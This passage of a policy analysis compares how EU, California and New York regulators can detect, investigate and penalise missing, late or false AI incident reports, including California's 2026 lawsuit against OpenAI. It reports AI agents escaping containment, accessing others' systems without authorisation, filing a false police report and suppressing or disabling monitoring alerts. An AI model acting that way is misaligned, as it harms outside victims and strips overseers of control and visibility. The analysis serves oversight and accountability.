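| The AI Office asks for more information | What the Office thinks is missing; the two weeks have not started | Nothing official |
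| The AI Office investigates and finds the risk acceptable | Three members advise on the investigation and may learn the result | Probably nothing |
| The AI Office investigates and the company adds safeguards | Three members advise on the safeguards | Perhaps an updated summary from the company |
| The Commission restricts or withdraws the model | Three members advise on the decision | Customers notice, and the Commission would probably announce it |

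If the AI Office closed the alert, the member would not know why. Officials might have read the Model Report and found strong safeguards, doubted the researchers' methods, or lacked the staff to investigate. Only the first explanation would reassure her much. The Office could tell her which was true by sending the panel a short statement of reasons in confidence.

She could respond by proposing a published opinion on how to test models for this kind of ability. The secretariat could remove details that would help an attacker, and the opinion would not have to name the company. Readers would learn that the experts thought existing tests might miss a serious danger, but not what had happened to the alert.

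A request from the AI Office for more information could be a greater obstacle than a refusal. If the Office wanted proof that only the company had, the panel member would have to seek the company's records through a rapporteur. Meanwhile, the alert would remain incomplete, and the model would stay on sale unless the Commission acted on its own initiative.

California and New York have no equivalent panel. A scientist in San Francisco who read the same paper could write to the Attorney General or fill in Cal OES's public form, but neither office would have to reply or decide anything by a deadline.

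## Checking the reports and penalising failures

The AI Office's two-week deadline for responding to an alert matters because the Office can then demand a company's records and test its model. Cal OES can do neither, and New York's DFS office has no explicit power to do so. In both states the Attorney General has to obtain the evidence, by subpoena or in a lawsuit. The penalties differ even more. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

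### Who would notice a missing, late or false report?

When a company doesn't report an incident, officials have to learn about it from a victim, a researcher, a journalist or an employee. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reported that OpenAI and other AI firms often disclosed escapes by their agents weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

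Four advocacy groups suing five AI developers give more examples in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They allege that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. In each case an outside organisation held some of the evidence, but outsiders would have none if a model misbehaved only on its developer's own computers.

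A late report is harder to recognise than a missing one. California's 15 days run from the day the company discovers the incident, but the only date requested on the reporting form is that of the incident. If a company reports on 1 June that its model injured someone on 1 March, Cal OES can't tell whether the company found out in March or in late May. New York's form has the same gap. To prove that a report was late, officials would need internal messages or security logs showing when the company discovered the incident.

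Officials can catch a false report only by comparing it with another source, such as an employee's account, the company's public transparency report or the original test records. Of the three jurisdictions, only the EU has an AI law that lets officials demand those records directly.

### What the European Commission can demand

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the Commission three main powers, which the AI Office uses on its behalf:

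1. **Information.** The Commission can require a provider to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Its request must state the purpose and the deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.
2. **Evaluation.** If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk. The provider must give access to the model through a software connection or other technical means, and the Commission can ask for source code.
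3. **Measures.** The Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under the third power, the Commission can, in the Act's wording, "request" measures, but it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Before using any of these powers, the AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider in a "structured dialogue". If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.

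The Commission can ask for information without evidence of wrongdoing. In the earlier example, a company left a deception test out of the summary it sent to California and New York in June 2027. If the company also left the test out of its Model Report in September, the AI Office could ask for the results of every deception test on the model. If the answer looked incomplete, the AI Office could then run its own tests.

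The AI Office must consult the European AI Board before it evaluates a model, and the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". These articles also don't let officials enter a company's offices and copy its files, a power the Digital Services Act gives them over large online platforms, so an official who suspects that a company has hidden a record still has to ask the company for it.

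### What the states can demand

SB 53 requires Cal OES to receive and review reports but gives it no power to demand more detail. If an official asks for it, the company can legally refuse.

State courts let California's Attorney General issue investigative subpoenas without proof of a violation, so he could in principle send every large frontier developer the same questions at once as a routine check. But his office has many other laws to enforce and is more likely to act after a scandal. If a company resists, he has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. He may also need a subpoena to obtain the internal-use summaries, because SB 53 does not clearly allow Cal OES to give them to him.

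The RAISE Act gives the office in New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) no explicit right to demand a developer's test records. DFS can subpoena records from banks and insurers, but it is unclear whether that power extends to AI developers. The state's Attorney General can subpoena companies when investigating repeated fraud or illegality. The DFS office could still use regulation to improve oversight, for example by requiring incident reports to state when the company first learned of the incident, which would make late reports much easier to spot.

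| Authority | Can it obtain records? | Can it test the model? | Can it order changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Yes, by formal request | Yes | Yes, including withdrawal from the market |
| Cal OES | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees | No |
| California Attorney General | Yes, by subpoena | Probably only through a lawsuit | Only through a court |
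| DFS office | No explicit power beyond the disclosure statement | No explicit power | No explicit power |
| New York Attorney General | Yes, by subpoena | Probably only through a lawsuit | Only through a court |

### Staff and expertise

A regulator also needs staff who can understand the information it obtains. Singer and colleagues write in their Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Better reporting is at least as urgent as evaluation capacity, because even skilled staff at Cal OES cannot verify a claim if they have only a four-field form and no right to ask for more.

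Michael Chen, one of the same report's writers, has since joined Cal OES. Another of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has moved to OpenAI. Cal OES therefore has at least one official who knows the subject well, but the companies it oversees are hiring from the same small group of specialists.

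The other offices are also building up their staff. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that, soon after legislators passed SB 53, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". New York's DFS office can pay for hiring from its levy on large developers, while Cal OES has no such levy. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though only some supervise models. It can also call on its scientific panel and pay outside experts to test a model.

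Governments can also make up for a shortage of officials by having companies pay for independent audits. Illinois will require them from 2027, and Reuters reported that some members of Congress had proposed security audits for the most powerful models. An auditor would see far more than Cal OES does now. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can avoid the strict ones, so officials would still need enough expertise to judge the auditors.

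California also has a financial interest in the companies it regulates. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Bonta has sued OpenAI anyway, but this interest gives legislators a reason to be cautious about tougher penalties.

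### Which failures carry a penalty

The penalties in both state laws apply only to large frontier developers, apart from California's separate fines for violating whistleblower rules. New York's RAISE Act forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Davis Polk notes that the Attorney General can seek penalties only for such statements about a company's compliance with its own framework. California's SB 53 penalises both kinds of statement.

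| Failure | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late incident report | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Missing internal-use summary | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No such duty |
| Missing public framework or transparency report | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No direct equivalent in the Act |
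| False statement about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million | No penalty | Same maximum, at least for false answers to a formal request |
| False statement about following its framework | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Same maximum, at least for false answers to a formal request |
| Breach of its own framework | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No separate penalty, but it may be evidence of a breach of the Act |
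| Refusing records or access to the model | No penalty in SB 53; a court can enforce a subpoena | No penalty in the RAISE Act; a court can enforce a subpoena | Same maximum |
| Missing disclosure statement or unpaid levy | No such duty | $1,000 a day, plus any levy owed and costs | No such duty |

In the example of the omitted deception test, California's Attorney General could argue that the June summary was misleading about catastrophic risk. New York's Attorney General would have to argue instead that the summary was too incomplete to count as a filing, or that the company had broken or misrepresented its framework.

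Under the state laws, a company can be penalised for breaking a commitment in its framework, even if the law did not require it to make that commitment. This makes firm commitments enforceable, such as a promise to test every model for deception before engineers use it. It also gives companies a reason to weaken their wording, for example by changing "will" to "may" in the next version. Both states require frameworks to cover certain subjects, which limits how much a company can remove, but neither sets a minimum standard for the commitments.

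In the EU, the Commission can fine a provider that "supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", but the phrase appears in a clause about formal requests and may cover only the answers to them. A provider could therefore argue that the clause does not cover a false Model Report, which it sends under a voluntary code. The AI Office can close this gap by formally requesting the same information, because a false answer would then clearly be punishable.

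The Code's deadlines are not law either. If a signatory took eight days instead of five to report stolen model weights, the Commission could fine it only by showing that the company had intentionally or negligently broken the Act's rule against "undue delay".

### How much a large company could pay

Suppose a signatory with €20 billion in worldwide turnover hides a serious incident that it should have reported in all three jurisdictions. The maximum EU penalty is 3 per cent of its turnover, or €600 million. The maximum is $1 million in California, and also in New York if this is its first violation there. The EU maximum equals about 11 days of the company's turnover, while California's equals less than half an hour.

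Repeated failures bring larger penalties. If the company made an assessment each quarter for a year but sent neither state any internal-use summaries, it could owe $4 million in California. In New York it could owe $10 million, with $1 million for the first missing summary and $3 million for each of the other three. A disclosure statement a year late would add $365,000 in New York. Neither statute defines what counts as one violation, so a lawyer might argue that a report 60 days late is 60 violations. That argument is weak in New York, where legislators set a daily penalty for disclosure statements but not for incident reports.

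For companies with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum fine in the EU is €15 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less. A developer with €100 million in turnover could be fined up to 15% of that in the EU, but would face no penalty in California or New York for failing to report.

A company deciding whether to hide an incident would also consider the chance of being caught. If that chance were one in ten, the expected penalty would be at most €60 million in the EU and $100,000 in California, where legal fees could exceed that amount before a court ruled.

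These numbers alone may be a poor basis for judging the states. A company gains little by hiding a report that the public will never see, and a public accusation of concealment could drive away customers and staff. Very large penalties might also lead companies to file every minor event, giving officials more reports than they can review. These arguments are stronger for a short incident report than for an accurate account of a dangerous test result, because that account could lead to questions, delays and an investigation.

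Companies will probably pay less than the EU maximum. The Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and take account of commitments made under the Code. It must also give the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. If fined, the company can appeal to the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission gained its powers in August 2026 and began using them that month, when the AI Office sent providers formal requests for information. The AI Office did not need a company to report an incident before sending them.

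Its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are more specific and cover every case in which a model breached containment. A company that left a known breach out of its answer to a formal request would risk a fine for that omission alone, even if it had not been required to report the incident at the time. This matters because lawyers disagree about whether the duty to report covers unreleased models. The companies could raise the same objection to the requests, but they would have to refuse openly or answer truthfully.

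The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine, an evaluation or a restriction under these powers. Four months is a short time for a case of this kind, and the Commission may be satisfied with some of the answers, which it has not published.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. Reuters called it the first lawsuit by a state over the AI agents' cyberattacks. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

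California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state's claim under this law concerns misleading statements about safety and agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. For the nuisance claim, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Neither claim requires the state to show 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

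California may have avoided suing under SB 53 because Cal OES had already decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, which would have weakened a claim over a missing report. Another possible reason is that the state can win only money under SB 53, whereas under the other two laws it can ask a judge to change how OpenAI works. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the lawsuit seeks monitoring systems and secure test environments.

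Some of the allegations closely resemble SB 53 violations. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk and breaches of a published framework, though an internal policy may not be part of that framework. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes, so the state could still bring SB 53 into the case.

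The complaint also refers to an event that fits SB 53 better than the Hugging Face attack does. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent did this during ordinary work, the exception for tests of deception would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agent had deceived OpenAI and that the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's public disclosure makes concealment hard to allege, but the public does not know whether OpenAI also told Cal OES.

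California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI had supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some incidents in general terms. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bonta opened his investigation and served a subpoena in September. IBTimes UK dates a subpoena to October, and the complaint refers to more than one.

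OpenAI did admit to more than 80 losses of control, which Bonta described as "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that this is OpenAI's own count and not a list of confirmed cyberattacks. Without the details, the state can't tell how many resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many ended harmlessly inside the test environment.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to share information. He pointed to its technical report, the independent reports and its stronger safeguards. In September, OpenAI had published a framework for disclosing incidents, in which it promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters.

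Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has published a great deal about one attack but could still be withholding most of what it knows about the other cases. A judge who reads the subpoenas and the replies will be able to decide whether it is more easily than to decide the question of nuisance. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But a court can also count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per communication. If a court counted OpenAI's statements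 about safety this way, the penalties for them could exceed those for the escapes.

Other developers may face similar action. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The advocacy groups' lawsuit names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business alongside OpenAI.

Those groups can't collect SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can seek, and the RAISE Act expressly rules out private lawsuits. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the groups can ask for a court order but not civil penalties, and they must show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. An advocacy group may be able to meet that requirement by showing that it diverted staff time to deal with the problem.

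If either lawsuit goes far enough, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. They could then learn when a company discovered an incident and what it left out of its reports. The companies will probably ask the judge to keep trade secrets and security details confidential, but California courts require specific reasons for sealing evidence filed in a case.
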